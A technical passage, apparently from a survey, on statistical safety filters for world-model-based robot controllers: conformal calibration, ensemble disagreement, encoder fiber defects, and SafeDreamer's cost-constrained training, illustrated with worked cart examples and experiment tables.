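A long run of zero scores can slow this adaptation. ACoFi's allowance is never negative, so it always covers a score of zero, and δ(t) can rise past 1 without a miss. With δ = 0.2 and η = 0.05, 400 such steps would take δ(t) from 0.2 to 4.2. It would then take 80 misses in a row to bring δ(t) back to 1, and the allowance would stay at zero until then. Capping δ(t) at 1 avoids this without weakening the limit on excess misses.

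Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, V(z′) falls below its predicted lower bound on at most a fraction δ of all steps, which they call a soft guarantee. They also conclude that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the steps under the nominal policy meet the safety constraint. This does not follow, because the theorem limits violations of the bound across all steps, not separately for the nominal policy. In one of their tests with δ = 0.2, the backup policy controlled about 424 of 1,000 steps. The theorem allows 200 violations in 1,000 steps, and if all of them occurred under the nominal policy, they would make up 35% of its 576 steps.

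The first experiment used a simulated car with DINO-WM as its world model. During training the car drove at constant speed, but in some tests its speed varied at random between zero and twice the training speed. Over runs of about 600 steps, the learned value fell below the minimum on an average of 3.8 steps with a fixed-threshold filter and 2.0 with ACoFi. When the steering varied as well, the averages were 3.4 and 2.4. The car reached all its goals with both filters.

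In the second experiment, a DreamerV3 controller drove a car among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Policy | Steps with V below zero | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, δ = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

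ACoFi cut the number of low-value steps by up to a factor of seven compared with the fixed threshold, and took over only slightly more often. Both filters kept the car from reaching most of its goals. The main safety measure in both experiments is the learned value V, so the results show that ACoFi keeps the car in states where V is high. They don't include how often the car hit something.

### The lowest value within the observed error

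Disagreement and critic error are indirect signs of model error. The filter in *When World Models Lie* directly measures the distance between the predicted latent state ẑ and the actual latent state z. Adaptive conformal inference converts recent distances into a radius. To check an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and searches a ball of that radius around it for the lowest safety value V. If that value is below a threshold, the backup policy takes over.

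If the cart's predicted state is 5.4 m and 4 m/s, B = 0.6. The worst state in a ball of radius 0.1 around that prediction is slightly closer to the wall and slightly faster, which lowers B to about 0.37. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, a ball of radius ε lowers it by at most Lε. Searching the ball is therefore less cautious than subtracting Lε, and the designer doesn't need to know L. But the search follows the slope of a neural network and can stop at a local minimum, so the true worst case may be lower. The ball may also contain latent states that correspond to no possible scene, which makes the filter more cautious than necessary.

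The radius has an upper limit, which the researchers calibrate on held-out trajectories in the same way as UNISafe's threshold. Without it, an infinite threshold would put every latent state inside the ball, and the filter would reject every action. But the limit also stops the ball from growing when the model is least accurate.

The ball covers the error of a single step, after which V still relies on the original model. On the wet floor, the reduction of about 0.22 makes the filter brake a few tens of centimetres earlier at 4 m/s, but the cart needs an extra 4 m to stop and still hits the wall at more than 2.5 m/s. The cart's controller also gets no early warning, because the model is wrong only about the brakes. While the cart coasts across the wet floor, the model's predictions are correct and the radius does not grow.

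Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) account for errors more than one step ahead. They use conformal calibration to bound the latent prediction errors, and a robust planner then uses these bounds to tighten the constraints along the planned trajectory. The method relies on calibration data that represent the floor the cart will drive on.

### A slippery zone

The paper that introduced the pessimistic filter compares it with UNISafe, ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter, using its own experiments and choice of disturbances.

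In the first test, a simulated car with a DreamerV3-style model drives towards an obstacle and enters a slippery zone that multiplies its speed by 1.5. The car collides under each of the other filters. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changes and stays below the threshold until the collision, because its networks were trained on data in which the car moved at normal speed and so make the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's score stays at zero for several steps after the car enters the zone. Its critic learned from the same wrong model as the value used to check it, so the two can match when both are wrong.

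The distance between ẑ and z rises sharply as soon as the car enters the zone, because each new image shows the car farther along than predicted. The ball grows, the pessimistic value drops, and the backup policy steers around the obstacle. The test shows that ensemble disagreement can miss a large model error, though one staged example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* supports the same conclusion in simulated driving, using a world model whose predictions lose track of obstacles. Ensemble disagreement was no better than chance at flagging these cases, with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

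A large prediction gap does not show whether the model or the image is wrong, since mud on the camera lens can also produce one. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses a world model's surprise to reject faulty sensor readings, which means relying on the model when the two conflict. The pessimistic filter becomes more cautious instead. Caution is reasonable whether the model or the image is wrong, provided the backup policy is reliable, but that policy acts on the same muddy images. None of these signals responds to a hazard that the encoder leaves out of the latent state.

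### A vase and a tomato

In the next simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. With only the model's natural errors, the pessimistic filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other filters. In one run, the ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

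The researchers then introduced two kinds of mismatch. They changed the model's time step from 0.1 s to 0.05 or 0.2 s, or fed it images that were two or four steps old. The pessimistic filter kept the highest success rate and failed much less often than ACoFi and the ordinary filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. The networks' predictions disagreed so often that the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. The pessimistic filter also left more runs unfinished than it had without the mismatch. After the backup policy had pulled the arm back, the nominal policy sometimes could not resume because it had not been trained with such interruptions.

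A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | All four filters prevented a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the pessimistic filter and UNISafe, few with ACoFi and the ordinary filter |
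| Images 10 steps old | The best of the other filters prevented half as many as the pessimistic filter |

At 15 steps per second, the old images were about 0.67 s out of date. They still looked familiar, which may explain why UNISafe did worse here than with the forceful throws. The pessimistic filter took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others, and the limit for the arm was 67 ms.

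Old images and wrong time steps almost always create a gap between prediction and observation, which is what the pessimistic filter measures. The results are good evidence that the filter responds to such errors, but weaker evidence about errors that build up slowly or appear only when the backup policy acts.

### Coverage is not safety

The theorem for the pessimistic filter combines the adaptive rule with the calibrated limit on the radius. With a probability of at least 1 − δ_cal,

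share of steps with the error outside the ball ≤ δ + δ_traj + finite-time term.

The tolerance δ_traj is the share of steps in a trajectory that may exceed the radius limit, and δ_cal is the chance that a new trajectory exceeds that tolerance. For the 200-step example, δ and the finite-time term add up to 0.195. Adding the tolerance of 0.1 used in the simulated arm test brings the total to 0.295, so the error may be outside the ball on 59 of the 200 steps. On the real arm, δ was 0.2 and both δ_traj and δ_cal were 0.25. Under the theorem, the error may then be outside the ball on 45% of the steps, plus the finite-time term, and one run in four may exceed this limit.

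Lowering the miss rate would still not bound failures, because the misses can fall on the steps where an error causes a failure. For example, the cart at 6 m and 4 m/s on the wet floor brakes fully and hits the wall after about 1.2 s, or 12 steps. If the error leaves the ball on all 12 braking steps but there are no prediction errors on the other 188 steps of a 20-second run, the miss rate is 6%, well within the 10% target.

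Even if the ball covered every model error, the system could still be unsafe, because V could be wrong about the states inside the ball or the backup policy could fail to carry out the manoeuvre that V is based on. Some errors outside the ball are also harmless, such as when the cart is farther from the wall than predicted.

To make a statistical claim about safety, a designer has to calibrate a score that measures it. *How safe am I given what I see?* (2024) trains world-model-based predictors for image-controlled systems and calibrates their predicted chance that the system stays safe. The guarantee then applies to the safety prediction itself, but the data must include both safe and unsafe outcomes from the controller in question.

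### From one step to a whole run

A guarantee for a single step also weakens over many steps. Suppose the filter has at most a 0.01 probability of accepting an unsafe action at each step. The union bound adds these per-step limits, which is valid however the steps depend on each other. Over 100 steps the sum is 1, so the bound gives no useful limit on the probability of accepting at least one unsafe action.

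If the steps were independent and each reached the limit of 0.01, the probability of at least one error in 100 steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It could be as low as 1% if the errors always occurred together in the same rare runs. The per-step guarantee holds in both cases.

A union bound of 5% over 100 steps requires a rate of 0.0005 per step. Conformal calibration then needs at least 1,999 unsafe examples, compared with 99 for a rate of 0.01. The same 5% bound over 1,000 steps needs at least 19,999.

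The guarantee for the filter of Mootz and colleagues, described in the opening section, is slightly different because its rate applies to unsafe proposals. If the nominal policy proposes an unsafe action three times per run on average, a rate of 0.01 gives a bound of 3% per run. But the designer has to know how often such proposals occur, and each proposal must resemble the calibration examples.

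Calibrating on whole runs avoids the addition. The designer gives each run a single score, such as its largest prediction error, and 19 runs are enough to set a threshold that a new run's score exceeds with a probability of at most 5%. However, a run of 1,000 steps then counts as only one data point.

### When the filter changes the data

Exchangeability is hard to maintain once the filter changes the runs. Suppose an engineer records the calibration runs on the wet floor with a driver who never brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². The largest speed error per step is then 0.025 m/s. The filter brakes at 2 m/s², which produces an error of 0.1 m/s, four times the largest error in the calibration set.

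If an engineer records new runs with the filter on and uses their errors to reset the threshold, she gets a different filter, which is the same circularity as with ε. She can avoid this by fixing the filter first and using the new runs only to estimate how well it works or to set a separate alarm.

An alarm that ends the run preserves more of the guarantee than a filter that redirects it. The alarm doesn't affect the run until it sounds, so if the engineer calibrates it on the largest error in each run, the stated false alarm rate still holds. A filter can weaken the guarantee because once it changes an action, every later state may differ from those in the calibration runs.

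Adaptive conformal inference does not have this problem, because its bound holds for any sequence of errors, including one that the filter influences. The pessimistic filter needs the assumption again because the limit on its radius is calibrated. Its developers acknowledge that the theorem's assumption can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

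## What the encoder leaves out

A filter that measures model error compares one latent state with another. If the encoder drops a quantity that matters for safety, both latent states lack it, and they can match perfectly while the machine approaches failure. Reducing the model error ε does not help, because the latent model may already be exact.

### One answer for a whole fiber

Suppose the cart's encoder processes one image at a time, so the latent state contains the position but not the speed. A cart standing still at 8 m and a cart passing 8 m at 4 m/s then have the same latent state, although B = 10 − p − v²/4 is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. They lie on the same fiber, the set of physical states that the encoder maps to one latent state. Any function of the latent state has a single value on a fiber, so a filter that relies on such a function must either keep the safe cart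 from moving forward or let the other one hit the wall.

The designer can assume the cart is always moving at its maximum speed. If that speed is 4 m/s, the cart never needs more than 4 m to stop, so a filter that treats every position beyond 6 m as unsafe never classifies a cart as safe when it can't stop in time. The filter rules out 4 m of track because the encoder omits the speed, and a finite margin is enough only because the speed has a limit.

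The latent safe set of Lutkus and colleagues, which leaves out such mixed fibers, assumes the same worst case. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues measure the loss from this assumption and ask when it is finite. They write h for true safety, a function of the physical state that is non-negative when the machine is safe. This h is unrelated to DreamerV3's memory. A certificate is a function of the latent state that does not exceed h at any physical state the machine can reach.

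### A hidden coordinate that grows

The missing speed at least leaves a trace, because the next position depends on it. Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which the missing quantity leaves none. It has two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only the first:

```
visible    dx₁/dt = a
hidden     dx₂/dt = x₁ − k·x₂
encoder    z = x₁
safety     h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂
```

The action is a, and k is the rate at which the hidden coordinate x₂ decays. When k = −1, x₂ grows instead. Suppose the controller does nothing (a = 0) and x₁ = 0. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and h remains 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, then h = 1 − 0.05e^t, which falls to zero after 3 s, −6.4 after 5 s and about −1,100 after 10 s.

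In both runs, z and a are zero throughout. The latent model dz/dt = a is exact, so ε = 0. The function 1 − z stays at 1 and meets the barrier condition for every decay rate λ. A certificate would need a value at z = 0 that never exceeds h during the second run, but h has no lower bound in that run, so no such value exists. The proof relies on the hidden coordinate being unobservable from z, unstable, and able to lower h without limit.

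No monitor of latent states and actions can detect the failure either. The two runs produce identical records, so an alarm computed from them would sound in both or in neither. The failure therefore can't be detected from ensemble disagreement, critic errors, or the gap between predicted and encoded latent states that *When World Models Lie* relies on.

A cartpole whose encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed has the same problem. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is. Mootz and colleagues started two runs with the pole tilted 0.1 rad. In the first, the cart was at rest in the middle of the track, and in the second it was 1.5 m off centre and moving at 0.5 m/s. The latent states and model errors were identical, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 s and 1.8 s respectively.

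### Removing one of the three properties

Suppose the hidden coordinate can lower h by less than 0.5, as in h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂). Since tanh never exceeds 1, the function 1 − z − 0.5 never exceeds h, so it is a certificate. Keeping z at or below 0.5 therefore keeps the system safe, even though the hidden coordinate is still unobservable and still grows. The cart on the wet floor is a similar case. If the encoder cannot distinguish wet from dry but the brakes always decelerate the cart by at least 1 m/s², the barrier 10 − p − v²/2 is valid on both floors.

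Alternatively, the hidden coordinate might affect the visible one, with dx₁/dt = a + c·x₂. The controller can then compute x₂ as (dz/dt − a)/c. With c = 1, an error of 0.02 in the measured rate dz/dt causes an error of 0.02 in x₂, but with c = 0.01 it causes an error of 2. Averaging for longer reduces the noise, but x₂ keeps growing in the meantime. How the difficulty scales as c approaches zero is an open problem.

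If k is positive, the hidden coordinate settles, and the important quantity is its final distance from zero. In another of the paper's examples, x₁ stays at 0.5, x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8, and the barrier 1 − z is 0.5 throughout.

| Decay rate k | Highest x₂ | Lowest h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 or below | no limit | no limit |

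### The transfer bound

To measure the loss, the designer picks a reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D is the largest drop in h from the reference to any reachable state on that fiber. For the cart with the position-only encoder, D is 4 m when the reference is the cart at rest. In the table, with x₂ = 0 as the reference, D is 0.4 for k = 0.8 and 2.5 for k = 0.1.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a trajectory which starts with B ≥ −Lε/λ satisfies

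h ≥ B(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lε/λ + D),

where the last D is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The barrier condition has to hold in the latent model, D has to be finite, and B may not exceed h at any reference state. The margin Lε/λ is the earlier one for model error. The true state lies on the same fiber as the reference, so its h is at most D lower than the reference's, which is at least B.

Because this lower limit is negative, the theorem only bounds the size of a violation. To keep h non-negative, the designer has to shift the barrier by both margins and recheck it, as with the margin for model error alone.

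D can be hard to compute fiber by fiber, but contraction gives an upper bound. Suppose the hidden coordinates start within a distance V₀ of zero, any two hidden trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least k, and the visible part drives the hidden part at a rate of at most κ. The hidden coordinates then stay within V₀ + κ/k of zero. Two states on a fiber are at most twice that far apart, so D is at most 2(V₀ + κ/k) times the steepest slope of h along the fiber. For k = 0.8 in the table, the bound is about 1.4, while the true defect is 0.4.

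### A test for linear systems

If the machine is linear, with ds/dt = As + Ga and z = Cs, the designer can find out which missing directions are dangerous. Two states that produce the same latent states also receive the same actions, so the difference d between them changes according to dd/dt = Ad, and the controller has no influence on it. The test has three steps:

1. Find the directions d for which Cd, CAd, CA²d and so on are all zero. These never affect the latent state.
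2. Among them, find the directions that grow under A.
3. Check whether h changes along any of the growing directions.

If h does not change along any of these directions, the system is safety-detectable. D is then finite, and every barrier that meets the other conditions of the theorem transfers to the real machine. If h changes along even one of them, no continuous certificate exists, whatever policy acts on the latent states. The test uses only A, C and the slope of h, so a designer can run it before training a policy or a barrier.

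The result assumes that h is linear plus a constant, the starting states are bounded, the visible part of the state stays bounded, and no hidden direction is on the border between growth and decay. The negative half of the result also requires the starting states to include a small ball around a state whose trajectory does not become safer without limit. In the counterexample, x₂ is hidden and growing, and h falls by 0.5 per unit of x₂, so the system fails the test. It would pass with h = 1 − x₁.

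An encoder may discard a quantity that keeps growing if safety does not depend on it. The two-vehicle encoder of Lutkus and colleagues discards the vehicles' positions on the road. Safety depends only on the distance between the vehicles, so they can drive on indefinitely without causing a fiber defect.

### Why training can discard the wrong direction

Toso, LeCun and colleagues prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) that a controller acting on latent states can stabilise a linear system only if every direction that does not decay is observable from those states. They also show that a common training method does not ensure this.

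The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the next latent state without reconstructing the image. One term of its loss penalises prediction errors, and another keeps the latent states spread out so that the encoder cannot map everything to one point. Both terms can reach their minimum even if the encoder leaves out every unstable direction. Suppose it keeps only the decaying coordinates and scales them to a standard normal distribution. If those coordinates evolve on their own, the prediction error is zero and the spread is ideal. This proves only that such an encoder exists, so training may still find a better one. But in two linear examples, including a linearised cartpole, training found no better encoder, and the resulting controllers did not stabilise the systems.

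Toso and colleagues add a network that has to reconstruct the action sequence of a short trajectory from its first and last latent states. They prove that, in a linear system with sufficiently varied actions, exact reconstruction is possible only if the encoder keeps every direction that the actions can reach in that time. The theorem does not cover features of the scene that the actions cannot move, such as a fixed obstacle.

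### Sixty cartpole encoders

Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for learned encoders that compress the cartpole's four state variables to two numbers. Safety was 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end. They trained 30 plain encoders and 30 whose loss also rewarded recovering the cart's position from the latent state. Both sets imitated an expert controller equally well, but the typical error in the recovered position was 14 cm for the plain encoders and 0.6 cm for the others.

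These are the two sets of encoders from the discussion of model error. The encoders that kept the position had the higher average error, so choosing by model error would have favored the wrong set. The estimated fiber defect separated the sets completely, with a median of 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for those that kept the position. The plain encoders gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the middle of the track and one about 1.5 m away.

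The bound certifies nothing unless the barrier's highest value exceeds the sum of the two margins. With λ = 4, this condition held for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to keep the position and for none of the 29 plain ones. Raising λ did not help the plain encoders, because it reduces only the margin for model error.

The researchers left out the thirtieth plain encoder because its controller drove the cart off the track in one of five runs. The barrier value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track. The cart stayed on the track with the other 59 encoders, so the counts show where the theory gives useful results, not which controllers behaved safely.

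The study also had advantages that an image-based controller lacks. The encoders received the true physical state, and training used the state's exact rates of change and an expert with full information. The estimates of ε and D come from samples and may be too low. The researchers did not build a filter that enforces the shifted barrier. Their theory assumes a static encoder, so it does not yet cover a recurrent one like DreamerV3's.

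### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests the problem on a real robot arm and distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the machine is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a violation once it has happened but do not allow the model to foresee it.

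In the experiment on the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The researchers trained Dreamer world models on 180 recorded lifts. When the filter used an ordinary colour camera and an infrared camera, the arm lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. When the filter used only the colour camera, the arm failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

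In a simulated version, a vehicle stood on a hot area, and the colour image showed overheating only after the vehicle had left. The backup policy that used only colour images learned to stop on the hot area. The classifier penalised only visible failures, and driving away could make a failure visible, so standing still had a higher learned safety value.

The prediction gap came from an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A spill meant more than five grains were visible. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of failure below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With an added touch sensor, this happened once.

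Kim and colleagues detect estimation gaps by measuring approximately how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. In the wax task, the colour image removed about 22% and the infrared image 80%. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because safe images are far more common. For the bottle, the colour image removed 96%, since spills are easy to see once they happen. This doesn't show whether the model can predict a spill, so the researchers check for prediction gaps separately by having the model predict 16 steps ahead without new images and comparing the prediction with what happened.

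The amount of missing information does not show how the missing quantity will behave. A pan on a hotplate settles at a steady temperature, so the hidden dynamics are stable and the fiber defect is finite. But if that temperature is above 72 °C, a certificate that has to cover every pan left on the plate must count them all as unsafe.

### What the two remedies changed

For the wax, the researchers trained a model that received only colour images but also had to reconstruct the infrared images. This training cannot add temperature information to the colour images, and the estimated share of uncertainty removed was still only 15%. Yet the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

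It had learned that lifting cools the wax, but it could not determine when lifting was necessary. It intervened at a mean infrared brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), when the limit was 0.75. The filter with the infrared camera intervened at a mean of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07). The remedy probably worked so well because lifting early is safe at any temperature. If the safe action depended on the hidden temperature, learning what each action does would not be enough.

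For the rice, the researchers changed only the filter's threshold. They used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, with a target of accepting at most 12% of the actions that would cause one. The threshold on the predicted failure probability became 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Each combination in the table had 50 trials:

| Sensors | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: pour allowed |
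|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target. But the camera-only filter allowed almost the same share of pours whether the bottle was full or empty, as one would expect if it could not tell them apart. Calibration prevented most spills by refusing most pours, including 82% of the harmless ones.

### Counting the safe actions a latent state wastes

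Calculating D requires the true state, but recorded data usually contain only images, actions and whether the outcome was safe. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues define a quantity, the overlap, that can be calculated from such data. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, because two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

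Suppose the data contain 100 safe transitions in three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |

The overlap is 60%. To accept no unsafe transitions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in cells 2 and 3, including 60 safe transitions. It can accept cell 1, so the lowest refusal rate it can achieve for safe transitions on these data is 60%. A single unsafe transition in cell 2 accounts for 50 of the 60 safe refusals, so the measure is sensitive to rare or mislabelled events.

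The overlap also depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so overlaps are comparable only at the same cell size.

### Three places to use the safety labels

The researchers used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block stands at a random position. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

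The first design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on top of it with the safety labels. The second includes the labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels. Conformal calibration set all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so that the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other.

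| | Classifier on top | Labels in world-model training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, 100 latent cells | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs the filter separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted among those unsafe only because of the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
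| Runs ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other designs, whose filters often stopped the ball altogether.

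The first filter met its 2% target overall, yet it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Conformal calibration bounds the average acceptance rate over all unsafe actions, so a low rate for walls can offset a high rate for an obstacle that the latent state omits. A designer who knows the kinds of hazard in advance can calibrate on each separately, but a filter that cannot distinguish the scenes would then have to refuse even more safe actions.

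The world model in the first design was trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues, but moving the block changed the model's latent state by only about 0.001% of the typical distance between scenes. This fits the limit of their theorem, since pushing the ball cannot move the block.

The refusal rates depend on more than what each latent state contains. The classifier that Mootz and colleagues used could also separate transitions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions and not 96%. The same classifier refused 26% when it received the full physical state, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder. The full state contains everything relevant, so part of the separate encoder's advantage must come from presenting the information in a form that a small network can use.

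The separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap with 50 latent cells (52–54%) and with 200 (37%), but the other two designs switched order. All results come from one maze and one world model. The first two designs were each trained only once, and in the tests with the planner the separate encoder used a different classifier, the one trained with it.

Adding safety to an encoder's training can work better than it did in the second design. Tabbara and colleagues compared pretrained image encoders and found that when the safety loss could adjust the encoder, average violations rose in only 2 of 18 cases. For one version of DINOv2, violations by a simulated car fell from 4.96 to 0.60 per run. In a harder driving task, they fell from 49 to 31, but the success rate also fell, from 44% to 26%.

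### Adding information or adding caution

An extra sensor gives the filter new information. Memory helps when several images together reveal what one does not, such as the cart's speed. The encoder has to combine those images before it discards information, because a longer record of latent states contains no information about a quantity that never affected them. Safety labels and separate encoders can recover details that the world model dropped, but only if the camera recorded them, because every encoder maps states that produce the same observations to the same latent state.

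Sensors available only during training are an intermediate case. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) uses this privileged information to shape a Dreamer agent's latent state and train its critic, and reports better safety and performance than existing methods. The agent learns to make better use of its observations, but those observations contain no more information than before.

A robot can also act to obtain information. In the theory, two states that are indistinguishable under the policy in use might be distinguishable under another. For example, an arm with a force sensor could weigh the bottle before tilting it. Choosing different actions does not help in linear systems, because if one sequence of actions cannot separate two states, no other can.

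Conformal thresholds, larger margins and worst-case predictions make a filter more cautious with the information it already has. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a filter that plans for the worst of several possible latent transitions. The filter improved safety even in a task without disturbances, where the uncertainty came only from partial observability and errors in the learned model. Caution can be enough when the hidden quantity has a limited effect and the designer can accept the refused actions, as with the rice. It does not help in the two-coordinate example, because the backup policy acts on the same latent state as the filter, and that state contains no sign that a correction is needed.

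Scene pairs are a practical way to find out which remedy is needed. If moving the block changes the image but not the latent state, the encoder has to change. If the image does not change either, the robot needs another view or another sensor. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists such interventions, along with probes of the latent state and tests of whether it retains hazards, as the minimum evidence that a world model's state is adequate. However, designers can only test for hazards they think of, and a test with blocks does not show whether the encoder retains information about a puddle.

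## What happens when the model and controller keep learning

Every check so far applies to one trained encoder, one transition model and one policy. A Dreamer-type agent usually updates all three many times. In each round of training, SafeDreamer, Huang and colleagues' version of DreamerV3, updates the world model on recorded sequences, then the critics and the actor on imagined ones. It then acts for one episode and adds the data to its record. A filter certified before a round therefore has to work with different networks afterward.

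### What each update does to the envelope

Suppose the cart's encoder outputs position in metres and speed in metres per second, and the filter uses B = 10 − p − v²/4. After an update, the encoder outputs position in units of two metres. The other networks adapt, so the model predicts as well as before, with the same loss. A cart at 9 m and 4 m/s now has the latent state (4.5, 4). The frozen formula gives B = 1.5, but the true value is −3 and the cart is about to hit the wall.

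A frozen filter becomes invalid when the encoder changes, even if the world model improves. The gap between ẑ and z cannot be used to detect the problem, because both use the new encoding. For example, SafeDreamer's latent state includes 48 discrete variables with 48 classes each, and its loss would not change if training renumbered the classes and the other networks adapted.

New dynamics can also make the safety value V outdated. Suppose the agent has driven on the wet floor and its model has learned that the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². The model now correctly predicts that a cart at 6 m and 4 m/s will crash, but a V trained on the old model still rates that state as just safe. The error bound ε also changes, and the maximum error can rise while the average error falls.

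V means the same thing under a new policy, because it describes the best evasive actions and not the task. But if the calibration runs came from a policy that drove at 2 m/s and the new policy drives at 4 m/s, the old and new runs are not exchangeable.

| What changed | What remains usable | What the designer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Recorded images and their labels | Encode the images again, retrain ℓ, V and the backup policy, estimate ε and the fiber defect again, recalibrate every threshold |
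| Transition model only | The labels and ℓ | Retrain V and the backup policy, estimate ε again, recalibrate |
| Task policy only | ℓ, V, the backup policy, and any ε that covers all states and actions | Record new runs with the policy and filter together, recalibrate, update any bound estimated only from visited states |

LatentCBF is an exception to the last row because its critic also learns from the task policy's trajectories.

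The human labels can be reused after every update, even when the encoder changes. The designer can also avoid the problem in the first row by freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does, or by giving the filter its own frozen encoder and model. The second option keeps the filter's meaning fixed while the task model changes, but the robot has to run two models. A simple schedule is to train new networks on stored data while the old ones run the machine, and to switch only after retraining and recalibrating the filter.

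A filter that works well makes failures rare in the new data, which can leave too few unsafe samples to retrain it well. If the share of unsafe samples falls from 20% to 1%, a random batch of 256 contains about 3 of them instead of 51. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) therefore keeps unsafe samples in a separate memory and draws a fixed share of every batch from it. *FAITH* (2026) also retains old unsafe and near-boundary transitions, and it holds the filter fixed during each update of the task policy. If the encoder changes, the memory has to store images, because latent states from the old encoder don't match those from the new one.

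### SafeDreamer puts a limit on expected cost

SafeDreamer handles safety without an envelope. The environment reports a cost, such as 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle, and the world model learns to predict it alongside the reward. The agent then maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit b. A Lagrange multiplier μ, a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically, turns this into a single objective:

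expected reward − μ · (expected cost − b), with μ ≥ 0.

Suppose one policy has a reward of 20 and a cost of 10, another has a reward of 15 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit b is 2. With μ = 0, the first policy scores higher. Its cost exceeds the limit, so training raises μ, and once μ passes about 0.56 the second policy scores higher.

One version of SafeDreamer uses this objective to train the actor in imagination and does not plan at run time. Another plans at every step by sampling 500 action sequences, predicting 15 steps of each, and scaling the predicted cost up to a whole episode. It discards sequences above the limit, samples new ones around those with the highest predicted reward, and repeats this for six rounds before executing the first action. With b = 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost over the 15 steps is below 0.03, so one confidently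 predicted collision rules it out. If too few sequences pass, the planner favours those with the lowest predicted cost, so it returns an action even when none meets the limit.

The limit is 2 rather than 0 because the learned cost is slightly positive even in safe states, so a limit of 0 could reject every plan. Another weakness is the short horizon of 15 steps, which covers 1.5 s at 10 steps per second. A cart at 8 m/s travels 12 m in that time but needs 16 m to stop. A third version adds the multiplier and a cost critic to the planner to account for costs beyond the horizon.

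In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested these versions on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark in which robots reach goals, push a box or press buttons among hazards. They trained for two million steps, ran each experiment five times, and evaluated over 10 episodes of 1,000 steps. The version without run-time planning earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe Dreamer agent, with 94.3% lower penalties for safety violations.

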